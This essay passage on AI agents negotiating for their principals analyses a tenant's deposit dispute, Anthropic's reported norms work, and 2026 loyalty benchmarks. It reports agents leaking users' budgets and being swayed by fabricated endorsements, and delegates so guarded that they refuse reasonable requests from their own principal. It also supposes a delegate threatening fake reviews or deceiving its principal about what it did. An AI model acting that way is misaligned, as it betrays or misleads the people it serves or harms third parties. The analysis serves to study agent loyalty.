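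Anthropic appears to be considering norms of this kind. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news article, relays an October 2026 Financial Times report on the company's talks with law firms. According to a person familiar with the work, Anthropic is studying what norms its models should follow when they negotiate with each other. The company declined to comment. Colliander writes that Anthropic has explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules, which he compares to a power of attorney. Anthropic is also weighing how often an agent should check back with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid.

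A signed mandate could record the tenant's reasons for her $333 minimum and whether an apology would change it. But it could protect the company more than the tenant. If the delegate accepts an offer that appalls her, her signature will make it harder for her to complain.

In at least one experiment, principals lost little when their delegates considered the other side. Colliander reports that in Anthropic's book market, half of the delegates had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless delegates did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. 凤凰网 adds that some cooperative delegates knowingly accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that nobody would go without. Employees swapping free books might be happy with that, but a tenant who needs her deposit might not be, and her delegate should have her permission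 before it gives up any of her money to benefit the other side.

### What tests of loyalty leave out

Several 2026 benchmarks test whether AI delegates are loyal, mainly by checking whether they keep secrets. *Loyal Agents* (2026) defines loyalty in terms of controlling information. In the paper's rental negotiations, GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints to the other side. When giving financial advice, it changed its recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and false urgency. For *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) wrote 75 test conversations to check for leaks and for the opposite fault, in which a delegate is so guarded that it refuses its own principal's reasonable requests. Even with seven loyalty rules in its prompt, Claude Sonnet had a harm rate of 19.4%.

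Liu's benchmark covers more of an agent's legal duties and shows that a successful deal can hide a breach. Across 17 open-weight models, 48% of the agreements violated at least one of the duties of loyalty, obedience and confidentiality. The best model handled 75% of the scenarios faithfully and the worst 6%, though Liu did not test the leading commercial models. In 30% of the situations, the principal raised the minimum partway through, as a tenant might after a rude email. Of the agreements that followed, 13% met the old minimum but not the new one.

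Guarding against such failures can make a delegate too cautious. When Liu gave one model Li and Shi's rules, the model committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

Liu counts an agreement as disloyal if it is worse for the principal than her current limit. This protects a limit set in anger as much as any other. But the simulated principal approves every offer at or above the limit, so it never rejects an acceptable price because of who is paying or what he has called her. If the tenant had never expressed her objection as a number, a delegate could get a perfect score and still accept the $200.

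These tests also treat revealing the principal's limit as a failure. In Liu's benchmark, a rule-based delegate that announced its limit got exactly that limit in every agreement, losing everything it had previously gained above it. Secrecy makes sense if the other side might have offered more. A landlord who was going to offer $450 will offer $333 once he knows the tenant will accept it. But a limit can't work as a commitment if the landlord never hears about it, so loyalty to the tenant might require disclosing the limit, which the benchmark penalizes.

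None of these scores measures how well a delegate understands the person it represents. Anthropic tried to measure that by comparing book rankings. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest certifying delegates, much as brokers must pass licensing exams, and testing whether each one has understood its client.

### Four delegates and one offer

Consider how four differently designed delegates would respond to the landlord's final offer of $200.

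| Design | Outcome | Likely error | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes money | Accepts, so she gets $200 | Ignores an objection she will still have next year | The tenant, and later tenants if the landlord learns that lying pays |
| Acts on her present feeling | Refuses, so both get nothing | Mistakes a bad mood for a grievance | The tenant, and the landlord if he was honest |
| Follows a $333 floor set in advance | Refuses, so both get nothing, unless he knew of the floor in time to offer $333 | Applies a number she chose before she knew the facts | The tenant and the landlord |
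| Advises her and returns the decision | Whatever she decides | She is tired or rushed, or the advice is slanted | Mainly the tenant, who also spends time on it |

How much these errors cost depends on how likely her objection is to last. Suppose that if it is a settled one, taking the $200 is worth −$100 to her, as before. If it is a passing mood, the memory of signing will bother her by only $50, so taking the money is worth $150. Refusing is worth nothing in either case. If both cases are equally likely, a delegate that accepts gives her an average of

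0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 150 = $25

and one that refuses gives her nothing. If the delegate asks her and she judges correctly, she refuses in the first case and accepts in the second, for an average of 0.5 × 150 = $75.

She won't always judge correctly. If she gets it wrong with probability *w* in each case, her average falls to

0.5 × *w* × (−100) + 0.5 × (1 − *w*) × 150 = 75 − 125*w*

which is still more than $25 unless she is wrong over 40% of the time. The test for settled concerns, with its fresh ratings a day later, should help her do better than that. The numbers are invented, but they show why a delegate should ask about a deposit and not about every $4 refund. Asking is worth the trouble when her feelings could change the answer and enough depends on it.

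Returning the decision has a drawback, however, since groups in *Choose Your Agent* gained most when the AI could act for the players. The paper mentions a compromise, delegation with a veto window, in which the delegate goes ahead unless its principal stops it in time. That would work well for small refunds but poorly for the $200 offer, because a tenant who missed the message at work would find that the delegate had settled the dispute without her approval.

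An adviser can also make the decision for her without seeming to. William Simon, quoted by Wistrich and Rachlinski, observed in 1991 that lawyers who think they are only informing clients still influence them through what they mention, the order they mention it in and what they emphasize. "You can have $200 today" and "he will keep $800 of your money" describe the same offer. The delegate should give her both descriptions, and its own opinion if she wants it.

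Unlike good advice, a floor can improve the landlord's offer if he can check it in time. Once he has made his final offer, the tenant's delegate would serve her better by asking whether she still wants to hold to the floor. But the floor is less credible if the delegate is known to ask. The tenant therefore has to give up some of the commitment to keep the chance to reconsider, unless she would clearly refuse the $200 either way.

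### When she wants him ruined

Suppose the tenant wants to ruin the landlord. She tells her delegate to refuse every settlement, post bad reviews of him under a dozen names, report him for a tax fraud she made up, and write to his employer every day until he loses his job.

The authority claim gives her limited power here, because she can't authorize a delegate to do what she has no right to do herself. The American Law Institute's duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions. The American Bar Association's rules go further, barring lawyers from using means that have no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay or burden someone, and allowing them to withdraw if a client insists on something they find repugnant. By these standards the delegate should refuse to write the fake reviews, the false report and the daily letters. It should refuse even if her hatred is entirely settled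 and the landlord did lie about the floor, since anger at a liar, even when apt, doesn't give anyone a right to make false claims about him.

The delegate may think malice is a bad reason to turn down the $200, but a lawyer would have to turn it down if she said to, and it is hard to see why software should have more power over her than a lawyer has. Her refusal costs the landlord $800. If he has told the truth, he doesn't deserve that, and the delegate should tell her so. It can also help her write one honest review and a truthful complaint to the housing authority. Those might hurt him badly, but they are useful to other people even if she sends them out of spite.

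None of the four designs supplies these limits by itself. A delegate that acts on her present feeling would start on the fake reviews tonight and harm the landlord. A $333 floor applies only to offers. An adviser can try to talk her out of her plan, but if she goes ahead, it still has to decide what it will do for her. The delegate that maximizes money has no interest in ruining anyone, but it has a reason to threaten a campaign of fake reviews if the landlord would pay $900 to avoid one.

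When a delegate won't carry out part of its instructions, it has to tell its principal. If it pretended to have sent the letters, or quietly took the $200 because it thought her vindictive, it would be deceiving her. It should list what it refuses to do and then ask her again about the $200, because she may have been willing to give up the money only because she thought she could ruin him.
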